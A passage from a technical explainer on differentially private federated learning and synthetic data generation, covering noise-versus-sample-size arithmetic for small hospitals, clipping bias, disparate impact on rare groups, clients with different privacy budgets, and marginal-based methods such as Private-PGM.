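| 1,000 | 70 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 700 | 7 |

With 100 times as many records, the sampling error is 100 times smaller and the noise error is 10,000 times smaller. For 10,000 measurements, the small hospital's noise error is about 3.5. The hospital would do better to ignore its data and report zero for every measurement, because the squared error would then be at most 1.

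Hospitals this small appear in federated research. *Fed-Heart-Disease*, a standard benchmark, has four sites with 199, 172, 85 and 30 training records, according to *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026). With 30 records, the noise exceeds the sampling error once there are three measurements. When *FLamby* (2022) tested private federated training on this benchmark, performance fell as $\varepsilon$ approached zero.

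### When a small hospital does better alone

Hospitals that do not trust the server must each add noise before they share anything. If 100 hospitals with 200 records each do this for 100 measurements, each hospital's result has a noise error of 0.035, and averaging the 100 results reduces it to 0.00035. A single hospital holding all 20,000 records would have a noise error of 0.0000035, a hundred times less. Auddy and colleagues proved that this extra error is unavoidable, because for a fixed total number of records the privacy part of the error grows in proportion to the number of sites. *Optimal Federated Learning for Nonparametric Regression with Heterogeneous Distributed Differential Privacy Constraints* (2024) also finds, for fitting curves, that it is best to keep the records at as few sites as possible. Secure aggregation and trusted hardware avoid the extra error because they let the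 noise protect the combined total.

A hospital that trains alone and keeps the model for staff who may already see the records needs no noise at all, so its squared error is just $1/n$. If it joins a federation of $m$ hospitals of the same size, both terms of the formula shrink by a factor of $m$, but it now has to accept the noise. Joining reduces its error only if

$$m > 1 + \frac{d\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 n} .$$

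At $\varepsilon = 1$, a hospital with 200 records and 100 measurements gains from joining a federation only if the federation has at least 8 members. With 1,000 measurements, the minimum is 71. Hospitals with 20,000 records and 100 measurements gain when just two of them work together.

This assumes that all the hospitals have similar patients. If the true averages elsewhere differ from the hospital's own by $h$, joining can add up to $h^2$ to the error, and recruiting more hospitals of the same kind does not reduce it. For the hospital with 200 records, an $h$ of 0.07 is enough to cancel the whole benefit. In the regression problem that Li and colleagues studied, the best achievable error is the smaller of two quantities, one for private training on the hospital's own data and one, which includes $h$, for federated training. *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (2021)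 similarly proves that, without privacy, either federated averaging or purely local training is optimal, depending on how much the clients differ.

A large partner can help a small hospital a great deal and get almost nothing in return, because the noise added for privacy obscures more of the information in an average when there are fewer records. With 100 measurements at $\varepsilon = 1$, the noisy average of 200 records is about as informative as an exact average of 25 records, while the noisy average of 20,000 is about as informative as an exact average of 18,700.

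### Measurements in small federations

Results from an early test on records from several hospitals fit this arithmetic. In *Federated and Differentially Private Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2019), private training at $\varepsilon \approx 1$ lost little accuracy when all the records were pooled. When the records stayed in separate hospitals, it often did poorly, especially at predicting deaths. Even without noise, federated training beat local training at predicting deaths in only five hospitals.

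*A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (Tertulino, 2025) used 466,351 admissions to an American hospital, with five of its care units as the clients. The models predicted which patients would die in hospital, and about 2% did. Each unit ran DP-SGD on its own records for 50 rounds.

| Measure | Without privacy | With privacy |
|---|---|---|
| AUC-ROC | 0.898 | 0.896 |
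| AUC-PR | 0.255 | 0.215 |
| Patients flagged who died (precision) | 22% | 14% |
| Deaths flagged in advance (recall) | 44% | 67% |
| Training time | 8 minutes | 34 minutes |

AUC-ROC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived, so random guessing scores 0.5. Privacy barely lowered this score. AUC-PR, which is more sensitive to false alarms when deaths are rare, fell by 16%. The private model caught more deaths but raised many more false alarms, and F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.295 to 0.230. A hospital that looked only at AUC-ROC would miss most of the loss in accuracy. Some of the fall in AUC-PR may be due to chance, because the non-private run in this comparison scored above that method's five-run average of 0.230.

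The five units got unequal protection, although all used a noise multiplier of 1.5. The emergency department, with about 80% of the records, had $\varepsilon = 1.19$, and the labour and delivery unit had 9.12. A small unit draws each record into its batches more often, so it benefits less from random sampling and would need more noise to reach the same $\varepsilon$. These values are for single rows of training data. Some patients had several admissions, and Tertulino balanced the data with artificial rows derived from real ones, so the guarantee for a whole patient is weaker.

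Hiding an entire care unit would not have worked with only five units. At the same noise multiplier, 50 rounds without sampling give a total $\rho$ of 11.1, or an $\varepsilon$ of about 34. Even for a network with 10,000 parameters, the noise vector in each round's average would be 30 times as long as $C$. Tertulino puts the $\varepsilon$ of such a scheme at $10^5$ to $10^6$, which implies far less noise and essentially no protection.

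Results on medical images are mixed. *An Enhanced Privacy-preserving Federated Few-shot Learning Framework for Respiratory Disease Diagnosis* (2025) divided 1,600 chest X-rays, half of them from COVID-19 patients, evenly among four clients. Accuracy was 81.7% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 85.2% at $\varepsilon = 8$, and at $\varepsilon = 16$ precision was only 1.0% below the non-private result. In *Federated Learning for Thoracic Disease Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, the average AUC dropped from 0.80 to between 0.60 and 0.64 at $\varepsilon$ values of 1, 15 and 30. The AUC stayed low even at $\varepsilon = 30$, which requires much less noise than $\varepsilon = 1$, so clipping or poorly chosen training settings may have caused much of the loss.

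The review *Safeguarding biomedical AI* cites a federated breast cancer model with 96.1% accuracy at $\varepsilon \approx 1.9$, compared with 96.0% for a centralised model without privacy. It attributes this result to balanced data and careful tuning, and reports accuracy losses of 5% to 10% at similar budgets where the data were imbalanced or had many dimensions.

Much of this evidence comes from simulated federations, in which researchers split one dataset among artificial clients. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification* notes that its simulation leaves out differences between real hospitals' scanners and patients, and that gaps of one or two percentage points between single runs may be due to chance. These limitations make claims of no accuracy loss hard to confirm, but they do not explain a drop of 16 points or more.

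### Larger cohorts

Where there are enough clients, the most direct way to reduce the accuracy loss is to include more of them in each round. In McMahan and colleagues' DP-FedAvg experiments, the private model needed 5,000 users per round to match the non-private accuracy of 17.5%. They estimated that the same noise multiplier would give 17.0% accuracy with 1,667 users per round and 16.3% with 1,250.

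The larger cohorts were drawn from the same population, so each user took part more often and $\varepsilon$ rose from 2.0 with the smallest cohort to 4.6 with the largest. With 100 million users to choose from, the cohort of 5,000 would have given $\varepsilon = 1.2$ at the same accuracy. Enlarging the cohort therefore works best when the population is also large. Four hospitals have no larger population from which to draw bigger cohorts, but they can use larger batches of records, up to the number they have, or find more partners.

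### Pretraining on public data

A model that has already learned general patterns from public data needs to learn less from the private records. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) measured the benefit on five collections of chest X-rays, each stored in one place rather than federated. The table shows the range of AUC-ROC across the five collections.

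| Starting point | Private training, $\varepsilon \le 1$ |
|---|---|
| Random parameters | 0.50–0.53 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet (labelled everyday photographs) | 0.59–0.75 |
| DINOv3 (a general-purpose image model) | 0.64–0.80 |
| Pretrained on other chest X-rays | 0.74–0.91 |

Models trained privately from random parameters learned almost nothing, and relaxing $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 9 raised their score by at most about 0.03. Pretraining on X-rays raised it by more than 0.2 in every collection. The pretrained private models scored higher than non-private models trained from random parameters, which scored between 0.52 and 0.77. A hospital with few records would probably gain more from a good starting model than from a larger privacy budget, if the public data resemble its own. The privacy guarantee does not cover the people in the pretraining data.

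### Training fewer parameters

Training fewer parameters also helps, since the length of the noise grows with $\sqrt{d}$. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a pretrained model's weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of them. If $W$ is a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, the corrected matrix is $W + BA$, where $B$ is 2,048 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 2,048. LoRA then trains 32,768 numbers instead of 4.2 million, which reduces the length of the noise by a factor of about 11 for the same $z$, $C$ and $m$. Small networks have a similar advantage. *HIV-PrivFed*, which estimates HIV risk from data on 13 European cities, uses about 9,800 parameters, so its noise is a tenth as long as that of a model with a million.

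Even with LoRA, training with few clients can lose a lot of accuracy. In the DP-LAC tests, Mehmood and colleagues used LoRA to adapt a pretrained language model with about a billion parameters across 1,000 simulated clients, a small number when the privacy protection covers whole clients. The model judged whether a sentence was positive or negative with 86.4% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 8$ but only 67.7% at $\varepsilon = 2$ (guessing gives about 50%). On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy was 46.3% at $\varepsilon = 4$ (guessing gives about 33%).

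### More computing power

More computing power allows larger batches, which dilute the noise, but only up to a point. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters under 18 levels of noise. They used the results to predict the best combination of model size, batch size and number of training steps for a given amount of computing power, number of people and $\varepsilon$, assuming that each person contributes one sequence of text.

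Private training works best with much smaller models. With $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. The usual rule for non-private training is 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, but McKenna and colleagues found that 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter was typically best for $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 10. Choosing the settings this way took 5 to 100 times less computing than ordinary configurations with similar accuracy and privacy.

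With data from 100 million people and $\varepsilon = 1$, extra computing stops improving the model at around $10^{20}$ operations and 114 million parameters. Larger batches drawn from the same people use each person's data more often, so staying within the privacy budget eventually requires enough extra noise to cancel the gain. Further improvement requires more people or a larger $\varepsilon$. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a model with a billion parameters optimally could require data from a billion people at $\varepsilon \approx 10$.

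Google released a model of that size later the same year. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports training it from scratch with $\varepsilon \le 2$, on 2,048 chips and with about 518,000 sequences per batch. With a noise multiplier of 0.614, the noise was only about $0.04\,C$ long despite the billion parameters. The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. The dataset's 13 trillion tokens would fill nearly 13 billion such sequences, far more than there are people.

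| Model | HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | TriviaQA (factual questions) |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion, not private | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion, not private | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. On these two tests, it did better than GPT-2 on factual questions but worse on continuations. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also finds that VaultGemma's writing is more factually accurate than GPT-2's but less accurate than Gemma 3's. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43%, against 52% for Gemma 3 and 28% for GPT-2, but on science topics it was barely ahead of GPT-2.

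A privately pretrained model is also a weaker starting point for further private training. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares VaultGemma with Gemma 2, a model about twice the size that was pretrained without privacy, on the same three-way sentence task. Fine-tuning with $\varepsilon = 3$ instead of without privacy reduced Gemma 2's accuracy from 87% to 79%, and VaultGemma's from 60% to 36%, barely better than guessing. The gap between the models was much smaller for sorting news articles by topic, where Gemma 2 reached 87% and VaultGemma 83% with $\varepsilon = 3$. For harder language tasks, the best results from private fine-tuning therefore still depend on pretraining without privacy.

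## Why do clients with unusual data lose more?

Published accuracy figures are usually averages over all clients or test records, and a client whose data differ from the rest can lose far more accuracy than the average. Local training pulls its model away from the others (drift), clipping shortens its updates more than theirs, and noise hides patterns that few clients share. Drift occurs even without privacy protection, which adds the clipping and noise.

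### Drift

In federated averaging, each client takes many training steps before it reports. If the clients' data differ, each model heads for whatever suits its own data, and the average of those destinations may not be the best model for the group. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning*, give an example with three clients and a model with one parameter, $x$. The clients' errors are

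$$\tfrac12(x-4)^2, \qquad \tfrac12(2x-1)^2, \qquad \tfrac12(6x+1)^2 .$$

The three gradients add up to $41x$, so the total error is smallest at $x = 0$. The clients' individual errors are smallest at 4, 1/2 and −1/6. If each client trains to completion before reporting, the server averages these values and gets 1.44. This average weights the clients equally, even though the third client's error rises much more steeply than the first's.

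Taking a single local step per round avoids drift, but training then needs more rounds, and each round uses some of the privacy budget.

### Clipping bias

Suppose nine clients send an update of +1 and one sends −9. The true average is 0, so the model should not change. With a clipping bound of 1, the −9 becomes −1 and the average becomes 0.8. This error is in the same direction every round, so it doesn't average out over many rounds as random noise tends to.

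Suppose a model has one parameter, whose best value is 1 for nine clients and −9 for the tenth, and each client's update is the difference between its best value and the current one. Without clipping, the model settles at 0, the average of the clients' best values. If updates are clipped to a size of 1, it settles at 0.89, close to the majority's best value, because the nine clients' updates of 0.11 balance the tenth client's clipped update of −1. The squared error of each ordinary client falls from 1 to 0.01, while that of the unusual client rises from 81 to 98.

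Drift and clipping can also partly cancel. In the three-client example, the model settles at these values (the best is 0):

| | One local step per round | Local training to completion |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0 | 1.44 |
| Clipping at 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

With full local training, clipping helps because it limits the client whose best value is farthest away.

A larger clipping bound $C$ reduces the bias but requires more noise. Smaller training steps do not avoid this trade-off. Zhang and colleagues prove that for linear regression, some choice of step size lets the clipped method reach the right answer, but their proof leaves out the noise. If the updates shrink while $C$ stays the same, the amount of noise does not change, so it becomes larger relative to the updates.

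The accuracy lost to clipping depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues set $C$ to half the average update length and added no noise. For AlexNet, an older image network, clipping lowered accuracy on handwritten characters by 0.2% when all clients had the same mix of data and by 3.6% when their mixes differed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the losses were 4.8% and 7.3%. With several other popular networks, the clients' updates were similar even when their data differed, and clipping did little harm.

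### Noise and rare groups

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) provides the best-known evidence of unequal losses. It describes a model trained to recognise handwritten digits, using about 6,000 images of most digits but only 500 of the digit 8. Without differential privacy, the model recognised 97% of the eights and 99% of the twos. When trained with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 6.23$, it recognised only 77% of the eights but 98% of the twos.

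Clipping alone and noise alone each reduced accuracy on the eights to 93%, and the large loss occurred only when both were applied. A random batch of 256 images contains about 28 of a common digit but only two or three eights. With $C = 1$, each image can pull the model by at most 1, and the noise in any given direction has a standard deviation of 0.8. The common digit's combined pull can therefore be 35 times as large as the noise, while that of the eights is at most about three times as large. Without clipping, the eights can make up for their small number because the model's mistakes on them produce very large gradients. Clipping shrinks those gradients, and the noise then hides much of the eights' remaining pull.

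Training for longer did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but raised $\varepsilon$. With only 50 examples of the digit 8, the model could not learn to recognize it at any $\varepsilon$ below 10.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar gaps for darker-skinned faces, tweets in African-American English and rare groups of species. Some of these tests mix several effects. For instance, the 500 darker-skinned faces came from a different photo collection than the 29,500 lighter-skinned ones, so the two groups differed in source as well as skin tone. Rarity only partly explains the gaps, since the private model did well on reptiles, which were fairly rare in the species data.

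The paper's federated experiment is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. It trained a next-word model on posts by 80,000 Reddit users, with 100 users per round. The detailed results contradict the introduction's claim that privacy hurt users with bigger vocabularies most. The private model was worse for users with 500 to 1,000 distinct words, about as good for those with large vocabularies, and much better for those with very small ones. The settings also imply a noise multiplier of only about 0.01, compared with 7 for Google's Spanish keyboard model. So little noise gives practically no privacy, so the experiment mostly shows the effect of clipping.

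Later research has largely accepted the finding. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) treated it as a problem to solve. In *Differentially Private Clustered Federated Learning* (2024), Malekmohammadi, Taik and Farnadi cite several studies in which minority groups lost more accuracy even under loose privacy guarantees, and attribute the gap to unequal clipping. In *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026), Xu, Zhang and Huang offer a theoretical reason. Their bound on the training error contains products of the clipping error and the privacy noise, so each can make the other worse.

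Live tests may miss such losses. Google's comparison of keyboard models, for example, averaged results over millions of phones, which could easily hide a loss among speakers of a minority dialect.

### Correcting drift with DP-SCAFFOLD

*SCAFFOLD* is a federated algorithm that corrects each local step for the client's usual bias. Noble, Bellet and Dieuleveut (2021), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, combined it with DP-SGD. Each client remembers $c_i$, its average noisy gradient from the last round it joined, and the server keeps $c$, an estimate of the average over all clients. A local step with learning rate $\eta$ is then

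$$y \leftarrow y - \eta\,(\tilde g_i - c_i + c),$$

where $\tilde g_i$ is the new noisy gradient. In the three-client example, the gradients at $x = 0$ are −4, −2 and 6, and their average is 0. The first client would normally head for 4. After the correction, its gradient at 0 is $-4 - (-4) + 0 = 0$, so it stays at the best shared value, and so do the others. The corrections cost no extra privacy because each client computes them from gradients that already contain noise.

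The gains were large when clients' data differed a lot. At $\varepsilon = 5$, DP-SCAFFOLD was about 20 percentage points more accurate than DP-FedAvg on the most uneven versions of two datasets, one artificial and one of handwritten letters and digits. At $\varepsilon = 3$, it was about 10 points more accurate on a dataset of handwritten digits. On the handwriting datasets, the two methods did equally well when every client had the same mix of data, as we would expect if drift caused the gap.

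Greater differences between clients barely affected DP-SCAFFOLD's own accuracy. On the artificial data at $\varepsilon = 3$, its best score was 44.4% with the mildest differences and 45.5% with the strongest. Both scores are low for a ten-class problem, and they depended on the number of local steps. With the strongest differences, five steps per round gave 45.5%, one step gave 27%, and 40 steps gave 22% because the privacy budget then allowed 72 rounds instead of 488.

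The privacy guarantees in these results cover single records, not whole clients, and the stated $\varepsilon$ is for protection against outsiders. The server receives each client's update separately, so the guarantee against the server is weaker by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{M/l}$, where $M$ is the number of clients and $l$ is the fraction that takes part in each round. With 100 clients and 5% per round, that factor is about 45.

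DP-SCAFFOLD also does not address clipping bias. Its theory assumes that no gradient is longer than $C$, but in the experiments each client set $C$ to the median length of its gradients, so clipping shortened about half of them.

### Recovering what clipping removes

Error feedback is a method for correcting clipping bias. Each client keeps a running total of what it has sent, and each round it sends the clipped difference between its current update and that total. If the updates stay the same, the client with −9 sends −1 in each of nine rounds, while the other nine clients send +1 once and then 0. After nine rounds the messages add up to 0, which is correct, but the server's total also includes nine rounds of noise.

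Shulgin, Malinovsky and colleagues (2025), in *First Provable Guarantees for Practical Private FL*, note that ordinary error feedback with clipping loses its benefit once privacy noise is added. They replace clipping with a smoother rule that divides each vector $v$ by $\alpha + \lVert v \rVert$, so the result always has length below 1. They prove that the resulting method converges when clients take several local steps, however much the clients differ. *Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates* (2025) reaches a similar guarantee by smoothing the gradients over time.

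These proofs matter because earlier ones assumed either that gradients have limited length or that clients do not differ too much. But the algorithm of Shulgin and colleagues has every client update its record in every round, even when it sends nothing, which hospitals could do but switched-off phones could not.

### Grouping similar clients

Sometimes many clients differ from the rest in the same way. For example, if hospitals use one of two kinds of scanner, a separate model for each kind could work better for everyone than a single shared model. But the server has to work out which clients belong together, and the noise added for privacy can make it group them wrongly. Early mistakes can persist because each model then trains on data from the wrong clients.

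Malekmohammadi, Taik and Farnadi designed a method for clients that each hold many records and run DP-SGD themselves:

1. In the first round, each client computes its gradients on all its records at once. The server sorts the resulting updates into clusters and calculates how likely each client is to belong to each one.
2. For the next few rounds, the server assigns clients to clusters at random according to these probabilities. The clients now use small batches.
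3. Once the cluster models have started to improve, each client chooses the one with the lowest error on its own records.

The large first batch makes the clusters easier to distinguish. If a client with 6,600 records uses one batch of 6,600 instead of batches of 32, the noise in its update falls about 3,000-fold at the same noise multiplier. The update itself also shrinks, because the client takes one step instead of 207, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves at most about 14-fold. Malekmohammadi, Taik and Farnadi illustrate this with rotated photographs at $\varepsilon = 10$, where the clients' updates separate more clearly with the full batch.

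Clustering has drawbacks even if the server groups every client correctly. Each client here adds its own noise, so dividing 100 clients into four equal clusters doubles the noise in each average. A client that resembles no other gains nothing, since a cluster of one is local training with unnecessary noise. The choice of cluster also depends on the client's records, so the privacy guarantee has to cover that choice as well as the updates.

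### Keeping part of the model on the client

Another option is to split the model into shared layers and personal layers. The client trains both but sends updates only for the shared layers. Those updates still need clipping and noise because they depend on the client's records. The personal layers need neither if nobody else sees them or their outputs.

Keeping some layers personal to each client helps mainly by improving the fit. Those layers can learn what clipping and noise would otherwise remove, such as a dialect or the effects of an unusual scanner. The noise itself falls only slightly. If a tenth of a model's parameters are personal, the noise vector in the shared part is 5% shorter than it would be for the whole model. Personal layers also carry risks. A client with few records may overfit them, and a hospital that lets outsiders query its personal model exposes layers that have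 no privacy protection.

A softer version gives each client its own complete model and penalises it for differing from the average. In the ten-client example, if the unusual client's model is pulled equally towards its own best value, −9, and the shared value, 0.89, it settles halfway between them, at −4.06. Its squared error then falls from 98 to 24.

According to Malekmohammadi, Taik and Farnadi, a 2022 comparison by Liu and colleagues showed that this kind of personalisation beat both a single shared model and purely local training at the same total privacy budget when clients differed moderately. They found it less suitable when clients form sharply different clusters, because it then pulls every model towards an average of groups with little in common.

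### Clients with different privacy budgets

Clients may also want different levels of protection. In DP-FedAvg, one dose of noise has to protect the whole cohort, so it must satisfy the client with the smallest $\varepsilon$. Xu, Hu and Kotevska (2025), in *Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy*, give a formula for a sufficient noise multiplier when the server samples a fraction $q$ of clients in each of $T$ rounds:

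$$z^2 = \frac{7q^2T\,\big(\varepsilon + 2\ln(1/\delta)\big)}{\varepsilon^2} .$$

At $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\varepsilon = 1$ requires about seven times as much noise as $\varepsilon = 8$. If 10 clients in a cohort of 100 insist on $\varepsilon = 1$ and the other 90 would accept $\varepsilon = 8$, those 10 increase the noise for everyone about sevenfold.

Xu, Hu and Kotevska's method, GDPFed, groups clients with similar privacy budgets. Secure aggregation reveals only each group's noisy total, and the server combines the totals. Grouping alone does not help. If the relaxed group needs 1 unit of noise, the strict group needs 7. When every client keeps the same weight, the noise in the overall average is $\sqrt{7^2 + 1^2}/100 \approx 0.07$ units, the same as if everyone had used the strictest budget.

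The benefit comes from giving the strict group less influence. If each strict client counts half as much as a relaxed one, the noise falls to 0.038. The noise-minimising weights reduce it to 0.011, but the ten strict clients then contribute 0.025% of the result instead of 10%. Sampling the strict group less often has a similar effect, because the noise multiplier it needs falls in proportion to its sampling rate $q$. An extended version of GDPFed optimises these sampling rates and also drops the less important parameters from each group's updates.

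When clients do not trust the server and add their own noise, a client with strict privacy requirements no longer forces the others to add more. The server must still decide how to weight the updates. Some methods use weights proportional to $\varepsilon$, but Malekmohammadi, Yu and Cao (2024), in *Noise-Aware Algorithm for Heterogeneous Differentially Private Federated Learning*, show that weighting each update by the inverse of its noise variance gives the least noisy average. For two clients with noise variances of 1 and 49, equal weights give an average with variance 12.5. Weights proportional to $\varepsilon$, in this case 8 to 1, reduce the variance to 1.4, and inverse-variance weights reduce it to 0.98.

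The variance also depends on a client's batch size, so a client with a large $\varepsilon$ can still send very noisy updates if its batches are tiny. A client could also overstate its $\varepsilon$ to gain influence, or to earn more if the server pays for data. Malekmohammadi, Yu and Cao therefore have the server estimate the noise from the updates themselves, by looking for a pattern they all share and treating the rest as noise. The method requires clients that differ only moderately, and it could penalise a client with unusual data by mistaking a real difference for noise.

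### Selecting clients by budget

Xu, Zhang and Huang use clients' privacy budgets to decide how often to select each client. A client that joins more rounds must add more noise in each to stay within its budget. Before training, clients report their budget $\varepsilon$ and number of records. The server then calculates selection probabilities that balance reducing noise against staying close to ordinary sampling, which selects clients in proportion to how much data they have.

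On CIFAR-10, the method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the alternatives. It reached 32.35%, compared with less than 23%, when 30% of the clients had an $\varepsilon$ near 0.5 and 70% had one near 10. With values near 2 and 8 instead, the gain was only about 4 points. On handwritten digits, with every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, accuracy rose from 18% to 68.5%. Selection can therefore help when training would otherwise fail, but the resulting models are still poor. Guessing gives 10% on either task, and simple networks trained without privacy recognise over 98% of digits.

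The most cautious clients may be left out. Xu, Zhang and Huang prove that their best solution gives every client a positive chance of selection, but that chance can be tiny. Suppose the server selects clients only to reduce noise, and all clients have equally many records. By the paper's noise formula, with a tenth of the records in each batch and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, a client with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is selected about 1/32 as often as one with $\varepsilon = 10$. If the server makes 10 selections in each of 100 rounds, from the same mix of 30 cautious clients and 70 others, nearly two thirds of the cautious clients would never take part.

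This is an extreme case, and the method normally limits how far the server departs from ordinary sampling. But clients who want strict privacy may well be more likely to have unusual data. The paper's example of such a client is someone with a sensitive medical condition. If training rarely samples these people, the model may work badly for them even if its average accuracy improves, so a fair test would report accuracy separately for clients with small privacy budgets.

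### What a declared budget can reveal

Telling the server each client's budget also helps an attacker. *IntraShuffler* (Riya, Kotevska and Sun, 2026) studies a server that sees each noisy update with its $\varepsilon$ attached. Because $\varepsilon$ indicates how much noise to expect, the server can train a program to remove some of it. In tests with 200 clients, this raised from 18% to 76% the share of updates that the server could link to the same client's updates in other rounds. A second program then guessed facts about a client's data, such as whether a household uses most of its electricity by day or by night. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

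| Client's $\varepsilon$ per round | No shuffling | Shuffling whole updates | IntraShuffler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 41% | 38% | 32% |
| Above 1, up to 4 | 63% | 55% | 34% |
| Above 4 | 81% | 72% | 36% |

The attack does not break differential privacy. These values of $\varepsilon$ apply to a single round, and a client took part in five rounds on average, so a budget of 8 per round adds up to about 40 under basic composition. The clients at greatest risk had accepted very weak protection, and the server gave their updates more weight because of it.

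IntraShuffler, the proposed defence, groups clients with similar budgets and mixes their updates one parameter at a time, so that no message contains a single client's whole update. The group's total stays the same, and in an electricity forecasting test the model's error was almost the same as with ordinary shuffling. The defence requires a shuffler that does not collude with the server, and groups large enough to hide each member. Since the server needs only each group's total, secure aggregation within groups could hide the individual updates without a trusted shuffler, but the clients' software would have to change.

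Neither defence hides the privacy budget if clients must declare it to the server. If people with a stigmatised illness tend to choose a small $\varepsilon$, the server can treat that choice as evidence of the illness before training begins, and adding noise to their updates does not conceal the choice.

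## How is the guarantee built into a generator of synthetic data?

A synthetic dataset is harder to produce well than a private federated model that does one job, such as suggesting the next word, because the dataset has to serve many purposes, including some not yet known. To give it a guarantee, the designer decides how the real records enter the procedure and adds noise at that point. In the usual methods for tables, the records enter as counts. In neural generators, they enter as gradients. In a newer method called Private Evolution, they enter as votes for samples that a public model has already made.

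### Counting a few columns at a time

Suppose a hospital's table has ten columns with ten possible values each, so $10^{10}$ different rows are possible. The hospital could count the patients matching each possible row, add noise to every count, replace negative counts with zero, and print each row the number of times given by its noisy count. One patient changes one count by 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 would give a reasonable guarantee. But the noise alone would create about four billion patients, far more than the 100,000 real ones. The hospital can't limit the noise to rows that occur in its data, because a list of those rows would itself expose people. Real tables can have far more possible rows. In 2018 the American standards institute NIST held a contest using records from the 1940 census, with 98 columns and about $5 \times 10^{205}$ possible rows.

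Most methods therefore count combinations of values in only two or three columns at a time, in tables called marginals. The marginal on age band and diagnosis, for example, has one cell for each pair of values. Like the hospital's count by age band, a marginal has a sensitivity of 1 however many cells it has, so measuring all its cells with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ uses only $\rho = 1/(2\sigma^2)$ of the privacy budget.

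If the hospital has a budget of $\rho = 0.5$ (an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.9 at $\delta = 10^{-6}$) and splits it evenly over 20 marginals of 100 cells, each marginal gets 0.025 and

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2 \times 0.025}} = \sqrt{20} \approx 4.5 .$$

With 1,000 patients, the average cell holds 10 of them, so the noise is 45% of the mean count. With 100,000 patients it is 0.45%. Adding a third column to a marginal gives it ten times as many cells, each with a tenth of the patients and the same noise as before:

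| Marginal | Noise as a share of the mean count, 1,000 records | 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Two columns, 100 cells | 45% | 0.45% |
| Three columns, 1,000 cells | 450% | 4.5% |

Measuring more marginals also adds noise to each one, and measuring 80 instead of 20 doubles it. A small hospital can accurately measure only a few small marginals, and its choice of marginals matters a great deal, because a generator can't be relied on to reproduce a pattern that nobody measured.

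Numerical columns must first be grouped into ranges, and poorly chosen ranges distort the data even before noise is added. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues give the example of a census column for capital gains, which runs from 0 to 100,000 but is zero for 91% of people. If an analyst divides it into 100 equal ranges and later replaces each range with its midpoint, the data will show all those people with gains of 500. Ranges that each contain roughly the same number of people avoid this, but finding them requires looking at the data, so that step needs its own share of the privacy budget.

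### From noisy counts to a table

Noisy marginals are inconsistent with one another, and some of their counts are negative. *Winning the NIST Contest* (McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon, 2021) shows how to repair them, with an example that uses census data on 1,000 people and heavy noise ($\sigma = 50$). The two measured marginals are sex by labour force status and labour force status by school attendance. The table shows the first.

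| | True count | Noisy count | After fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, status blank | 156 | 132 | 125 |
| Men, not in the labour force | 65 | 125 | 122 |
| Men, in the labour force | 316 | 244 | 255 |
| Women, status blank | 158 | 174 | 166 |
| Women, not in the labour force | 282 | 318 | 315 |
| Women, in the labour force | 23 | −21 | 0 |

This noisy marginal gives 443 people not in the labour force, while the noisy marginal on school attendance gives 458. After fitting, both give 437. Fitting also reduces the total error in the table from 251 to 213, with no further loss of privacy.

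The fitting program, Private-PGM, looks for the distribution $p$ over possible rows whose marginals come closest to the noisy ones. If $M_r(p)$ is the marginal that $p$ implies for a set of columns $r$, and $\tilde y_r$ is the noisy measurement, it minimises

$$\sum_r \lVert M_r(p) - \tilde y_r \rVert_2^2 .$$

Storing a probability for every possible row would be hopeless with 98 columns. Fortunately, one of the best solutions is always a graphical model, a product of factors with one factor for each measured marginal. The program therefore needs to store only about as many numbers as there are measured cells. In the census example, the model estimates the number of people of sex $s$ with school attendance $k$ as

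$$N(s,k) = \sum_{\ell} \frac{N(s,\ell)\,N(\ell,k)}{N(\ell)},$$

where $\ell$ runs over the labour force statuses. In other words, it treats sex and school attendance as unrelated among people with the same status.

Nobody measured that pair of columns directly. The model estimates that 219 women are at school, but the true number is 103. McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon call such estimates reasonable given the noise, which seems generous for a figure more than double the true one. Applying the formula to the true counts gives 126, so most of the error comes from the noise.

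In the last step, Private-PGM generates synthetic rows from the model. It rounds the model's expected counts instead of drawing each row independently, which would add sampling error. The model's expected count of people outside the labour force was 436.9. Rounding produced 437, and independent draws produced 468.

### Choosing the marginals at the start: MST

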